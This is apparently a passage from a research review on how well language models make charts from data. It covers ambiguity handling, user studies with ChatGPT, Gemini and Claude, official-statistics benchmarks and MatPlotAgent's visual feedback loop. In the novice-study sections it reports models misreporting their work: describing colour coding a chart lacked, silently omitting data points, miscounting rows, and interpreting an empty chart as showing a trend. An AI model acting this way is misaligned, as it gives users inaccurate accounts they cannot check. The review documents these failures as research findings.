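Scoring should separate harmless variation from errors. *VisInteract* (2026) proposes doing this by replacing the reference chart with a list of features the user requires or prefers, such as filters, calculations and chart type. A chart can count as a success if it has all the required features, even if it lacks some preferred ones. For the film request, the required features might be yearly values, the two genres and worldwide gross, with a line chart preferred. A bar chart would then be acceptable, but a chart of local gross would be an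 error.

This rule works only because the researchers know what the user wants. The model has only the word "gross" in the request. If it plots local gross, its chart fits the wording but not what the user meant, and comparing the chart with a single reference can't distinguish this from plotting budgets. Luo and colleagues instead accept every permitted reading, so a chart can get full marks and still answer a question that the user did not ask.

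It is therefore useful to distinguish errors from assumptions. A chart of budgets, or a count of players in place of games, is an error whoever made the request. A chart of local gross rests on an assumption that may not suit this user. If the user meant worldwide gross and the axis just says "Gross", the assumption becomes a silent error, because nothing in the chart shows which gross was plotted.

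### Asking the user or stating the assumption

One question would settle many of these assumptions. In *RSIV-Harness*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 640 chart-making conversations around such cases. "Show revenue" is unclear when a table has both gross and net sales. "Show the trend" could mean by month or by quarter, and "Top performers" could mean ranking people by revenue or by profit. They made sure that each conversation has at least two interpretations of the request that lead to different results, and that the user's reply to one clarifying question picks between them.

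Models rarely ask users to clarify ambiguous requests. Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, turned 747 requests from nvBench 2.0 into 2,251 conversations of up to ten turns, one for each accepted chart. In each conversation, a simulated user wants that chart, answers relevant questions and corrects wrong assumptions. With no special instructions, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 asked almost no questions and made more than one wrong assumption per conversation. Dutta and colleagues then gave GPT-5.4 two other prompts, one that told it to ask whenever a request was ambiguous and another that they had refined by studying its mistakes.

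| Prompt for GPT-5.4 | Final accuracy | Average turns | Wrong assumptions | Irrelevant questions (weighted) | Conversations free of all these faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 69.48% | 1.83 | 1.16 | 0.00 | 19.90% |
| Ask when ambiguous | 70.06% | 2.30 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 29.63% |
| Refined prompt | 69.30% | 2.05 | 0.93 | 0.20 | 32.03% |

The last column also excludes conversations in which the model repeated a question, which was rare here.

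A model that never asks for clarification would complete at most about 33 percent of conversations (747 of 2,251) without faults on this test. Even if it always drew one of the accepted charts, that chart would match what only one of the simulated users behind each request wanted. GPT-5.4 scored 19.90 percent, which suggests that some of its first charts matched none of the accepted readings. This is hard to reconcile with the 97 percent that Luo and colleagues found for the older GPT-4o. The two tests use different prompts and may match charts differently, so scoring may explain part of the gap.

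Asking the user a question before drawing the chart cut wrong assumptions by more than a third but left final accuracy about the same, largely because the simulated user notices and corrects every wrong assumption. A real person might see nothing wrong with an axis labelled "Gross" and use the chart. Asking first is therefore probably more useful in practice than these accuracy figures show.

GPT-5.4 sometimes asked unnecessary questions, such as whether to use a sum, an average or a count when the request already implied the answer. It also sometimes questioned a chart type that the user had chosen. Hostnik and Sokolov also had to balance missed problems against false alarms, in a feature that warns users when a request doesn't seem to fit the columns. They tested it by removing one column that the ChartLLM reference chart needed. At the lowest sensitivity, the feature warned about 46.6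 percent of the requests with a missing column and 17.8 percent of the unaltered ones. At the highest, it warned about 72.6 percent and 36.9 percent. Some of the extra warnings on unaltered requests may have been justified, because those requests were already ambiguous. Hostnik and Sokolov chose the lowest setting to avoid false alarms.

The benefit of asking also depends on the model. In *DV-World*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested models on 50 chart-making tasks, each with about three ambiguities and a simulated user to question. Asking improved Gemini 3 Pro's performance by 23 percent, but some weaker models did worse when they asked. The best model scored 40.43, against 79.60 for people. In 60 percent of GPT-5.2's errors, it had established what the user wanted but failed to produce it.

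If the model states its assumption instead of asking a question, the user doesn't have to answer anything. The model can draw the chart at once, label the axis "Mean worldwide gross" and add a sentence saying that the table also has local figures. The user can then see the choice without having to ask about it afterwards, as people did with ChatGPT in *Vibe Visualizing* (2026). Dutta and colleagues did not test this. They left out replies that offer several readings at once, reasoning that each chart in such a reply is one more assumption.

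A stated assumption is useful only if the code follows it. In one of the VisEval tests, GPT-4 wrote a comment that described a different count from the one its code computed.

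## Novices making charts with ChatGPT

A wrong assumption does less harm if the user notices it and asks about it. In *Vibe Visualizing*, researchers at the University of California, Davis, studied whether people do this. They had 20 people with no training in charts use ChatGPT to explore a table of films or a table of cars, then reviewed every prompt, chart and reply.

The participants were 18 to 30 years old, and 14 of them were students. None had experience with Python, R, Excel or the charting programs Tableau and Power BI. Most had used chatbots, but only for everyday purposes such as help with writing. Each person used one of the two tables to do three tasks worded like requests at work. In one, the participant was building a dashboard for a film investor and had to show which genres typically perform better. Participants could talk to ChatGPT for as long as they liked. After each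 task they wrote down three to five insights and filled in a short survey.

This produced 60 sessions and 178 charts (an earlier version of the paper counted 175). Three of the researchers, all experienced in chart design, labelled the material in four rounds with 65 codes, such as "truncated axes" and "ambiguous prompt". They settled disagreements by discussion.

### How good the charts were

The coders judged 22 charts unusable, meaning that nobody could read anything from them, usually because the code was faulty or the marks were too crowded. They judged another 20 less usable, meaning that a reader could get little or nothing of interest from them. These 42 charts make up 24 percent of the total. In 26 of the 60 sessions, the participant got at least one of these charts or wrote down a false insight.

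The researchers had also agreed beforehand on the most effective design for each task, such as a scatterplot of horsepower against fuel economy, coloured by weight. Participants produced that design in 22 sessions. Some of the other 38 sessions also counted as successes, because the coders accepted other designs that followed the usual guidelines.

Every chart had at least one smaller flaw, and the average was 2.47. Seventy charts lacked units, 68 had labels that didn't suit the data (such as sums of money in scientific notation), and 50 had a truncated axis.

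Participants recorded 11 false insights, 10 of which came from charts that were poor, cluttered or badly designed. None was copied from ChatGPT's commentary, although ChatGPT misinterpreted 33 charts. The researchers conclude that bad charts misled people more than bad commentary did. The lack of copied errors is better evidence for this than the 10 insights from bad charts, which are weak evidence because if every chart has a flaw, nearly any mistake can be traced to a flawed chart.

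Some of the problems came from the participants' own prompts. Thirteen participants wrote at least one prompt that was ambiguous or could not lead to a sound chart. One asked for the "top 50 cars" without saying how to rank them, and another wanted 700 items each in its own colour. ChatGPT did not address the problem in 20 of the 22 unworkable prompts. Specifying charts in more detail didn't help people who lacked the background for it. The five participants who gave the most detail wrote 17 ambiguous or unworkable prompts between them, while the five who left most to ChatGPT wrote two.

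### Two film charts with opposite trends

Participants P11 and P16 both had the film table and asked for the trend in production budgets and takings over the years. ChatGPT drew them almost identical line charts, except that the trends were opposite because one chart showed the mean for each year and the other showed the total, as in the example of the seven films. The researchers use the pair as an example of ChatGPT choosing a calculation without telling the user. Only the chart of means fits the design the researchers had chosen for this task, a line of the mean or median over time.

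Neither participant could have discovered this from the picture. Each saw only one chart, which was tidy, readable and a reasonable answer to the request. The shape of a line doesn't show how many films each point represents or whether the software added or averaged their budgets. The size of the numbers might have given a hint, because a whole year's budgets come to far more than one film's, but only to a reader with clear units and a rough idea of what a film costs. The conflict is visible only when the two charts are seen together, as the researchers saw them.

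The interviews suggest that neither participant was likely to look further. P16 was among those who assumed that ChatGPT was reliable or left the checking to it. P11 was more doubtful and told the interviewer, "I don't really trust it when it comes to complicated graphs," but a line chart of budgets by year is a simple one.

A user who asked about the calculation would also have to understand the answer. *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* (2023) observed trained analysts and found they needed to understand operations such as sum, average and count to verify how the AI had grouped and calculated the data.

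### Checking and repair

Participants tried to verify the data three times in 60 sessions, by asking ChatGPT what equations it had used or how it had combined the values. This is a weak check, and in one of these exchanges ChatGPT described colour coding that the chart did not have. ChatGPT did not point out a problem in any of the 42 poor charts.

When participants noticed a problem, they usually failed to fix it. Of 16 attempts to remove clutter, 11 failed, as did 8 of 9 attempts to repair an unusable chart. P17 tried to clear up a crowded scatterplot by giving two variables separate vertical axes, but the result was unreadable. P9 asked for one small adjustment to make a chart easier to read and said that it "completely wrecked the entire chart". ChatGPT rewrites the chart after each new prompt, so it can make changes the user didn't ask for, such as changing the colours when the user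 wanted a different axis scale.

Participants nonetheless rated their satisfaction at 3.93 and their confidence at 3.73 on a scale of 1 to 5. They rated their intention to verify the output lower, at 2.93. In interviews, their two main reasons for trusting ChatGPT were that it did what they asked and that the charts looked clear, which have little to do with whether the numbers are right. P4 called the output "very understandable, clear and easy to understand", though P4's charts had an average of 2.4 design flaws each.

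People describe themselves as more careful than this. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025 and asked whether they check what generative AI gives them. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer, 75 percent said they did so at least sometimes. That figure may be so much higher than three checks in 60 sessions partly because people overstate their good habits, but the two groups were also doing different things. The survey covered every use of AI, and the most common check was to compare an answer with other sources, such as a web search. That method doesn't work for checking the average budget in a table the user has just uploaded. Some respondents (11 percent) said they check when a result looks suspicious or contradicts what they know, but a silent error would not prompt them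 to check.

The Davis participants were also role-playing with nothing at stake, so perhaps they could have found the errors if they had tried. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, tested this with ten marketing and sales professionals, who read written explanations of data analyses by an older model, Llama 3.1 70B. Every task carried a warning that the AI often made mistakes. The participants were asked to list the shortcomings, and the best three were offered a bonus worth 75 percent of their pay. Even so, no flaw was spotted by everyone, and all ten missed some that could lead to bad decisions.

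Noticing many of these flaws required no technical knowledge. In one task, the AI had to find how much sales would rise if the company chose the best price between $800 and $1,200, but it tried only $1,000. Five of the ten participants noticed. When Virk and Liu laid out the explanation in separate steps for a second group, eight of nine noticed, but when they also listed alternative methods for each step, only four of nine did. Participants were better at spotting errors than omissions. For example, most did not object when the AI explained peaks in sales without considering holidays.

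These were small groups reading text, so the exact proportions mean little, but the study makes it hard to blame the Davis results on laziness alone. By contrast, in *Exploring the Potential of Generative AI to Support Non-experts in Learning Analytics*, Ochoa, Huang and Shao gave novices and experts three tasks with educational data and ChatGPT. The two groups scored very similarly, and earlier expertise had only a small effect. Some training in data analysis may therefore protect people less than it seems to, at least on descriptive tasks.

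In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), 22 people used an AI tool for checking articles based on data. The tool often produced broken or wrongly scaled charts, but participants often disregarded the charts and still trusted its written conclusions.

### The same prompts with Gemini and Claude

To see whether other chatbots had the same problems, the Davis researchers sent the opening prompt of each session to Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the default models in Google's and Anthropic's chatbots at the time. They coded the replies the same way.

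| | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusable charts from the opening prompts | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Design flaws per chart | 2.47 | 0.72 | 1.05 |
| Replies that justified a choice of analysis or design (of 60) | 4 | 15 | 5 |
| Replies that suggested further steps (of 60) | 53 | 0 | 0 |

Gemini and Claude drew charts with fewer design flaws, often several charts per prompt, and more often chose suitably between the mean and the median. The difference in design flaws may be slightly exaggerated, because ChatGPT's 2.47 is identical to its average over the full sessions and so may include charts from failed repairs, which the other models never had to attempt.

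The newer problems were harder to see. Claude left out data points without saying so, including cars listed with zero horsepower, film genres with few films, and a year with only five cars. Some of these omissions were probably sensible, but users can't judge omissions they don't know about. Gemini also left out some film genres without explaining why. Claude wrote that it had analysed 719 films when the table had 709 rows.

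Claude usually built an interactive dashboard, which sometimes came up empty. Claude then interpreted the missing chart as if it were there, describing a "strong downward slope". The table lists zero unusable charts, so it evidently doesn't count these blanks. Cleaner charts did not come with more transparent calculations, and on this evidence a user of Gemini or Claude could be in the same position as P11 and P16.

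### What the researchers recommend, and how far the study reaches

The researchers give five design recommendations for making charts easier to critique, inspect, verify and repair. They say the model should review and improve its own chart over several rounds. The system should also state its analysis choices alongside the result and link each claim to its evidence. For repairs, they recommend menus and other controls that change one property of a chart without altering the rest.

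Reviewing the picture could help with many of the 42 poor charts, since their faults were visible. An automatic critic would have found no fault in P11's or P16's chart, so for those two the useful recommendation is to state the calculation. The researchers did not test any of their proposals, and they ask for studies of whether such disclosure helps users detect errors without demanding too much effort.

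The study had only twenty participants, all 30 or younger and mostly students, so it can show that these failures happen, but not how often they happen among users in general. The researchers also did not measure how well participants could read charts or data, so they can't say whether the more skilled novices did better. They report no statistic for how often the three coders agreed before discussion. This omission matters most for judgement calls, such as where "less usable" begins, and hardly at all for counting attempts to check the data or telling a mean from a total.

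The researchers also do not name the ChatGPT model that participants used, so we can't tell whether the 22 unusable charts came from a strong or a weak model. The results with Gemini and Claude suggest that the choice of model matters a good deal for such visible faults. All participants shared one ChatGPT account, and the researchers did not record whether its memory feature was on, though they saw no sign that anything carried over between sessions.

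### Linking claims to the analysis behind them

One of the recommendations, connecting claims to evidence, has since been tried in one form. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, Law, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) built a chatbot that analyses records of visits to an online shop. The model fills in a table by choosing from a fixed set of operations, such as filtering visits by device or averaging the visitors' ages, rather than writing free-form code. Each cell stores the steps that led to its value. When the model writes its answer, it links each claim to a cell, and a user who points at the claim sees the steps in a small panel. For an average age of 47, for example, the panel shows a filter for visitors who came through unpaid search, the 40,776 visits that remained, and then the average.

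In the second experiment, 90 people whose work involved data analysis rated ten statements on a scale from "very inaccurate" (−3) to "very accurate" (+3). Four statements were wrong. Two misreported a correct result, for instance by turning a ratio of 1,844 into "over 2,000". The other two came from calculations that left out a filter. One said email brought in roughly 45 percent of traffic from people aged 45 to 70, but the figure was for visitors of all ages.

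A third of the participants saw only the statements, a third also saw Python code and its output, and a third saw the panel of steps.

| Shown with the statement | Rating of correct statements | Rating of wrong statements | Overall reliability of the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.11 | 1.63 | 1.37 |
| Code and its output | 2.40 | 0.03 | 1.80 |
| Panel of steps, with errors in red | 2.79 | −2.17 | 0.77 |

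People who saw only the statements rated the wrong ones slightly higher than the correct ones, so plausibility did not help them identify the wrong ones. Those with the panel firmly rejected the wrong statements. Those with code were undecided about them on average, and one participant who had missed the errors said the facts mostly matched the code's output.

This does not establish that the panel helped people catch missing filters. For the wrong statements, Law and colleagues had coloured both the false claim and the conflicting part of the panel red, so the panel group got a warning that the code group did not. In practice, a second model would have to find the error before anything could be coloured red. Law and colleagues also averaged the ratings over all four wrong statements, with no separate result for the two with a missing filter.

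Without the red marks, a user would have to notice that a step was missing from a list, the sort of flaw that Virk and Liu's participants tended to overlook. A panel might help P11 and P16 more, because it would show the words "average by year" or "total by year". However, Law and colleagues had participants judge written claims rather than charts. They also measured only how accurate the statements seemed, and point out that a person who distrusts a claim may still not know how to correct it.

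## Charts from official statistics, with and without a feedback loop

The Davis researchers recommended that a model review its own chart over several rounds, but they did not try it. Suleymanli and colleagues, from Ghent University and Statistics Netherlands, tested the idea on the agency's public data. They had models chart the data in a single attempt, then gave one model tools to run its code, view the chart and try again.

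Ponsen, Puts and Toepoel (2025), in *How to cope with innovation and the pace of change*, describe projects at Statistics Netherlands that use language models to find figures in its public tables and present them as text or charts. They say the agency is cautious because governments rely on its figures to be accurate.

Suleymanli and colleagues wrote 25 requests for seven tables, covering milk and dairy, births in the Caribbean Netherlands, consumer prices, producer prices, industrial production, municipal accounts and population. They favoured tables that the public often visits. Seven requests were easy, eleven were medium and seven were hard. One easy request was for the volume of cheese production, and one hard request was for the seasonally adjusted daily turnover of wood manufacturers at home and abroad in 2020 and 2021.

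Eight models each had one attempt at every request. People answered 22 yes-or-no questions about each result, eight on the picture, seven on the code and seven on the data. Each group of questions has a score out of 10, which is the share of "yes" answers multiplied by ten.

### Newborn boys and girls by region

One request is "Plot the regional distribution of newborn boys and girls in Caribbean." The Caribbean Netherlands consists of three islands, so a good chart has two bars for each island, one for boys and one for girls. *Caribbean Netherlands; births, fertility, age mother* (2023), from Statistics Netherlands (CBS), gives these figures for 2022.

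| Region | Boys | Girls |
|---|---|---|
| Caribbean Netherlands (all three islands) | 142 | 137 |
| Bonaire | 122 | 107 |
| St Eustatius | 14 | 17 |
| Saba | 6 | 13 |

The table goes back to 2011, and the request doesn't name a year, so a model also has to pick one or combine several.

Claude 3.5 averaged everything into a single result for the whole Caribbean Netherlands. With the 2022 figures, a chart like that would show slightly more boys than girls and hide the fact that girls outnumbered boys on two of the three islands. The first row of the table is a total, which can also distort the average. The mean for the three islands is about 47 boys and 46 girls, but a script that treats the total as a fourth region gets 71 and 68.5, and a reader couldn't detect the error from the chart alone.

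The user asked about islands, but GPT-4o grouped the births by year and drew a line chart, which suits years but not islands, since islands have no natural order. Llama 3.1 also grouped by year, according to the researchers' description, and drew the girls' bars over the boys', hiding the boys' bar whenever it was shorter. Only o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering, grouped the births by region and put the bars side by side.

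| Model | Picture (of 8) | Code (of 7) | Data (of 7) | Total (of 22) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 14 |
| Claude 3.5 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 19 |
| GPT-4o | 7 | 6 | 3 | 16 |
| o1 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 22 |

The three wrong charts each lost only one mark for the picture. Claude 3.5's chart of regional births showed no regions but still received 19 of 22 marks, or 86 percent. All questions on the checklist have equal weight, so importing the right software library counts as much as choosing the right aggregation. A chart that doesn't answer the request can therefore score high, whereas VisEval would have failed it.

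Some marks also contradict the researchers' comments on the charts. The markers gave Llama the point for correct aggregation, although the researchers write that it grouped the births by year instead of by region. The markers also accepted that Claude's chart covered the whole request, although the researchers criticise it for leaving out the regions.

A single grading error changes a model's data score by less than 0.06 points. But if graders made one such error per chart, always in the same direction, the score would change by 1.4 points, which is more than the gap between many of the models. Small differences in score are therefore weak evidence that one model is better than another.

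### What the models got wrong in one attempt

These are the scores for all 25 requests. The eight unaided models come first, ordered by data score, followed by three configurations that had extra help.

| Model | Data | Code | Picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 7.37 | 8.97 | 7.50 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 6.74 | 8.57 | 7.00 |
| Claude 3.5 | 6.69 | 8.23 | 6.90 |
| GPT-4o | 6.00 | 7.94 | 6.20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 6.00 | 7.77 | 7.05 |
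| Qwen 2.5 | 5.71 | 8.63 | 5.85 |
| Gemma 2 | 4.91 | 8.23 | 5.55 |
| Llama 3.1 | 4.86 | 8.00 | 5.95 |
| o1 with design advice | 7.03 | 8.91 | 7.80 |
| Claude 3.7 with loop | 9.43 | 9.83 | 8.90 |
| Claude 3.7 with loop and design advice | 9.43 | 9.71 | 9.05 |

Without the feedback loop, writing a script that runs was evidently the easier part of the job for the eight models, which averaged 8.3 for code, 6.5 for the picture and 6.0 for data. The best of them, o1, scored only 7.37 for data. Qwen 2.5, a small model with 7 billion parameters, outscored GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 on code but scored a full point lower than Claude on data.

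The code score partly depends on whether the script uses the right columns and filters. The data score also covers this, so a model that picks the wrong column loses marks on both.

Most models did worse on harder requests, especially in handling the data. They left out filters or applied the wrong ones, grouped by the wrong column, and skipped aggregation, which produced several overlapping lines instead of one. Some guessed column names that did not exist. Gemini often typed values directly into the script instead of reading them from the table, so the script would keep drawing the old numbers after the table was updated.

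Because the tables store periods as text, some scripts crashed when converting them to dates, and others treated each period as a separate category, which left the time axis out of order. The models also started some vertical axes above zero, exaggerating small changes, and printed the agency's internal codes as axis labels.

When the researchers added design principles, common pitfalls and a checklist to o1's prompt, its picture score rose from 7.50 to 7.80, but its data score fell from 7.37 to 7.03 and its code score barely changed. They suggest that the added instructions may have confused the model where the task needed precise logic.

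The evidence that design advice harms data handling is weak. With the advice, o1 gained six of the 200 marks for pictures and lost six of the 175 for data. GPT-4o lost four data marks on its newborn chart alone, so two similar failures would account for o1's whole drop. Claude 3.7 lost no data marks when the researchers added the same advice to the feedback loop.

### Finding the table in the first place

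The models in the single-attempt test received the column names and a sample row from the relevant table. A user of Statistics Netherlands would first have to find that table among thousands. The researchers built a search step that compares the meaning of the request with the table descriptions, but it ranked the right table first for only 36 percent of requests.

A system that always used the top result would thus start from the wrong table almost two times in three. Claude 3.7 could not have earned its high data scores that way, so it must nearly always have had the right table, either because the researchers supplied it or because the model found the file itself. Picking one file from a short list is much easier than searching the agency's whole catalogue, so the scores show how well models draw charts when the right table is supplied or easy to find.

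Newer models still struggle with these tables. *A Text-to-SQL Benchmark for Official Statistics* (Lageweg, Goes and colleagues, 2026) contains questions on 2,241 English and Dutch tables from the agency. The models had to answer with a database query instead of a chart, so the benchmark tests the work that comes before drawing. Lageweg also worked on the chart study.

The tables use codes instead of words. In one table, "A041907" stands for schools with 101 to 201 pupils and "2022SJ00" stands for a time period. To filter for small schools, a model must first find the matching code in a separate description of the table.

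Lageweg and colleagues measure how well a query selects the right data, using an F1 score over its columns and codes. When given the correct tables, GPT-6 Sol scored 0.87 on the English questions and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.84. When given the top five tables from a search instead, they scored 0.62 and 0.57. The search found every table needed for 65 percent of the English questions and 56 percent of the Dutch ones.

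Even with the correct tables, GPT-6 Sol missed at least one expected filter code in 17.7 percent of its English queries, and Claude did so in 19 percent. When a model missed a code, it usually filtered on a wrong one instead of leaving the filter out. Wrong aggregations were less common, appearing in 4.6 percent of GPT-6 Sol's working queries and 8.6 percent of Claude's. All four models tested chose wrong codes on 45 of 307 English questions, so asking a second model would not reliably expose the mistake.

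A query could also select the right data but return the wrong numbers. Among working queries that selected exactly the right columns and codes, only 76 percent returned all the right numbers and no others. A chart drawn from one of the remaining queries could have the right title and islands but the wrong heights.

### How the loop works

In the chart study's feedback loop, Claude 3.7 had five tools, which let it list files, read the first rows of a file, run Python code, view the resulting picture and ask a person for help. The process started with the table that the search ranked first.

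For the newborn request, the model could list the files and read the first rows of the births table. If the file is laid out like the published version, the first row would show the total for all three islands, which the model could leave out. The model would then plan the chart, run a script and use any error message to correct the code. Once the script produced a chart, the model could open the image and compare it with the request. A chart with years along the axis would clearly not match, and the model could rewrite the script to group by region.

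Claude 3.7 reviewed its own charts and decided when to stop revising them. Ecosyste.ms' *llm_visualization_results*, a catalogue entry for the study's public files, lists a limit of 25 rounds. The model never used the tool for asking a person questions, although the request about newborns did not specify a year.

With the loop, Claude 3.7 scored 8.90 for the picture, 9.83 for code and 9.43 for data. It lost 3 of 175 marks for code and 10 of 175 for data, while o1 lost 18 and 46 respectively.

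Between 15 and 23 of the 25 charts were free of data faults, because the ten lost marks could have come from ten charts with one fault each or from two bad charts. The data score of 9.43 therefore does not mean that 94 percent of the charts had the right data. Even 15 would be good for this task, but a user who can't tell which charts are faulty would want to know the actual number.

The charts also became more elaborate. When asked for the monthly volume of milk delivered between 2010 and 2015, the model with the loop and design advice added a red trend line, labels for the highest and lowest values, and an interpretation of the pattern in the legend. For the population by migration background in 2010, it drew a pie chart and a bar chart of the top ten countries of origin. The checklist did not penalise these additions. Suleymanli and colleagues warn that repeated revision could make charts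 too complex for their intended readers, but they did not test the charts on non-experts.

### Did seeing the chart help?

The researchers credit the improvement to the model's ability to inspect its plots, correct errors and adapt over time, but some of the gain could come from using a better model. They never ran Claude 3.7 without the loop, so their results can't separate the two effects. The nearest comparison is Claude 3.5, an older model with a single attempt.

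The loop also added several things that could raise the scores even if the model never looked at a chart. Reading the first rows of the data could keep it from guessing column names, and running the code would expose the crashes caused by unusual dates. The model also had up to 25 rounds to correct mistakes, while the others had a single attempt.

The gains give little reason to think that seeing the chart mattered most. Between Claude 3.5 and Claude 3.7 with the loop, lost marks fell by 90 percent for code, 83 percent for data and 65 percent for visual quality. Visual faults such as overlapping labels are the easiest to find by looking at the chart, yet the model fixed or avoided a smaller share of them. This evidence is only suggestive, because the change of model could have affected the three scores differently.

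However, all three wrong newborn charts had faults that a model could see by comparing the picture with the request. Two had years where the islands should be, and the third had no islands at all. Viewing the chart may well have helped with mistakes like these, though it would not have helped with a total row mistakenly included in an average.

A test that settled the matter would run Claude 3.7 on the same requests under four conditions:

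1. A single attempt, with no tools.
2. Tools for listing files and reading their first rows.
3. Those tools plus code execution and error messages.
4. All of these plus a view of the rendered chart.

The difference between conditions 3 and 4 would measure the effect of seeing the chart. Both would need the same limit on rounds, and in condition 3 the model should also have to reread its code before finishing, because it could find errors that way without seeing the chart. Several runs per request would show how much the results vary by chance. The requests would also have to be harder, since a model that already gets 172 of 175 code marks has almost no room to improve.

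The study's public files would allow an easier but rougher check. For the runs with design advice, they include the log and every version of the code, so someone could score the chart as it stood just before the model first viewed it and compare that with the final version's score. Any improvement would have come after the model saw the chart, though printed output might also have prompted it.

Other researchers have removed only the agent's view of its result. *EngiWorld* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents in engineering software, compared agents with and without an image-reading tool on 60 tasks where they could use it only to look at their own work in progress. The researchers concluded that rendered views help an agent check a part's shape but not its exact dimensions. The equivalent for charts would be noticing a wrong chart type but missing a wrong value.

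*How Far Can Coding Agents Go in Visual Generation?* (2026) reports a similar test, in which an agent using GPT-6 Astra wrote code to draw pictures and always received the results of running it. The agent met the benchmark's standard for structure 83.0 percent of the time without seeing the picture, and 85.6 percent of the time when it saw the picture after each drawing turn. This small gain may not carry over to charts, where the model must also choose and combine the data.

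The closest comparison for charts comes from the benchmark *Text2Vis* (2025), which used GPT-4o throughout to write charts for 1,985 requests and varied the feedback it received before one revision. A result passed if its code ran, its written answer was correct and its chart scored adequately. GPT-4o passed 26 percent of the time with no feedback, 34 percent with only the plotting library's error messages, and 33 percent with only a critic's comments on the picture.

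Comments on the picture produced slightly better charts than error messages did, with an average correctness score of 4.24 out of 5 against 4.02. But adding the comments to feedback on the answer and the code barely changed the pass rate, which was 41 percent with them and 42 percent without. GPT-4o was both the critic and the judge, so its scores may have favoured charts revised to follow its own feedback.

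Studies of MatPlotAgent come closer to making the missing comparison because they remove only the visual step. When Yang reran a system of that kind, however, part of its advantage over a single attempt came from completing more charts.

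## MatPlotAgent: having a vision model check the rendered chart

*MatPlotAgent* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which one model writes the plotting code and a second model looks at the chart and suggests changes. Similar systems appeared at about the same time, such as *AVA* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2024), whose agents adjust visualization software by looking at what it draws. But MatPlotAgent is the one that later researchers have copied, rerun and tried to beat, and it came with a public set of test tasks, MatPlotBench. Yang and colleagues also ran their system with and without a view of the chart, a comparison that the Statistics Netherlands study lacked.

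### The steps of the loop

Suppose a user supplies the film table and asks for a line chart of the average budget per year. The code-writing model first expands this request into detailed instructions on which libraries to import, which functions and settings to use, and how to prepare the data. It might decide to group the rows by Year, average the Budget column and plot the averages as a line, with years on the horizontal axis. If the user had asked only to "show how film budgets have changed", the model would probably choose between the total and the mean at this step, before writing any code.

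The same model then writes a script and gets up to three rounds of execution feedback to fix any errors.

Once the script produces a picture, the researchers give it to the critic with the user's request. Yang and colleagues mostly used GPT-4V as the critic, and Google's Gemini Pro Vision in some runs. They ask it to compare the choice of data, chart type, labels, titles and colours with what the user wanted. The critic then writes step-by-step instructions for changing the code, and the code-writing model revises the script. The critic never sees the reference chart that the researchers use for scoring.

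According to the MatPlotAgent paper, the vision model should check that the chart agrees with the data, but the published prompt gives it only the user's request, the rendered chart and a file name. The model can therefore check the plotted values if the user typed the data into the request, but not if the data are in a separate file.

The vision model is also prompted to give instructions on how to "enhance the plot" whether or not anything is wrong with it. The prompt encourages suggestions about clarity and appearance and does not include the option of leaving the chart alone, so it is likely to cause some over-editing.

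### The tasks in MatPlotBench

MatPlotBench has 100 tasks, each with a request, data and a reference chart. Yang and colleagues took 75 from the example gallery of the Matplotlib library and 25 from the gallery of OriginLab, a maker of scientific plotting software. To cover a wide range of charts, they included 3D plots, radar charts and Sankey diagrams, which show flows as bands of varying width.

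GPT-4 drafted the requests for the Matplotlib examples from their code, and GPT-4V drafted the others from the pictures. GPT-4 had memorised some of the Matplotlib examples, so the team replaced their data and wrote new code to draw the reference charts. Two people edited each request, and three researchers then checked the reference charts element by element to make sure the requests described everything in them.

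The requests are therefore very explicit, which gives a critic much more to compare the picture with than a request like "show turnover by region" would. The tasks also test difficult drawing more than difficult data work. Tang and colleagues classify MatPlotBench as requiring some calculation but no search for the relevant data, and point out that it doesn't check the numbers before they are plotted.

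GPT-4V scores the model's chart from 0 to 100 by how closely it resembles a reference chart, which counts as 100. A missing chart gets zero. The scoring prompt includes both charts but not the request or the data.

To test GPT-4V's scores, the team had people rate charts by GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. They drew 25 of the 100 tasks at random, averaged GPT-4V's scores and the human scores separately, and repeated this 100 times. The two sets of averages correlated at 0.876 for GPT-4's charts and 0.836 for GPT-3.5's. Missing charts probably raised these correlations, since people and GPT-4V both had to give them zero. The human raters followed a guide based on resemblance to the reference, so the correlations show that GPT-4V judges resemblance much as people do, but not that high-scoring charts have the right values.

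### Removing only the visual step

This table gives the average scores on MatPlotBench, from a single attempt to the full system.

| Setup | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 48.86 | 38.03 |
| Expanded request and error repair, no critic | 53.44 | 41.57 |
| The same, with Gemini Pro Vision as critic | 56.73 | 43.48 |
| The same, with GPT-4V as critic | 61.16 | 47.51 |

Visual feedback from GPT-4V added 7.72 points to GPT-4's score and 5.94 to GPT-3.5's. In both cases, this was about 63 percent of the full system's gain over a single attempt. The rest came from expanding the request and repairing errors.

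With Gemini as the critic, the visual step added only 3.29 and 1.91 points, less than half as much as with GPT-4V. Gemini may have been a worse critic, but GPT-4V was also the judge and may have favoured charts revised on its own advice. A judge from another company would have helped to tell these explanations apart.

The visual step also gives the model one more chance to rewrite its script, and some of the gain could come from that extra attempt. Yang and colleagues did not test a version in which the model rereads its code without seeing the chart. They also give no margin of error for the scores.

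The full system, with GPT-4V as critic, raised the scores of six of the seven code-writing models tested. Magicoder, a small open model with 6.7 billion parameters, rose from 38.49 to 51.70, which is higher than GPT-4's score from a single attempt. CodeLlama-34B fell from 16.54 to 14.18, perhaps because it couldn't carry out the critic's advice.

They ran a second test on the visualization tasks of the Qwen-Agent Code Interpreter benchmark, which measures the accuracy of what the code produces.

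| Setup | Hard tasks | Easy tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 66.7% | 60.8% | 63.8% |
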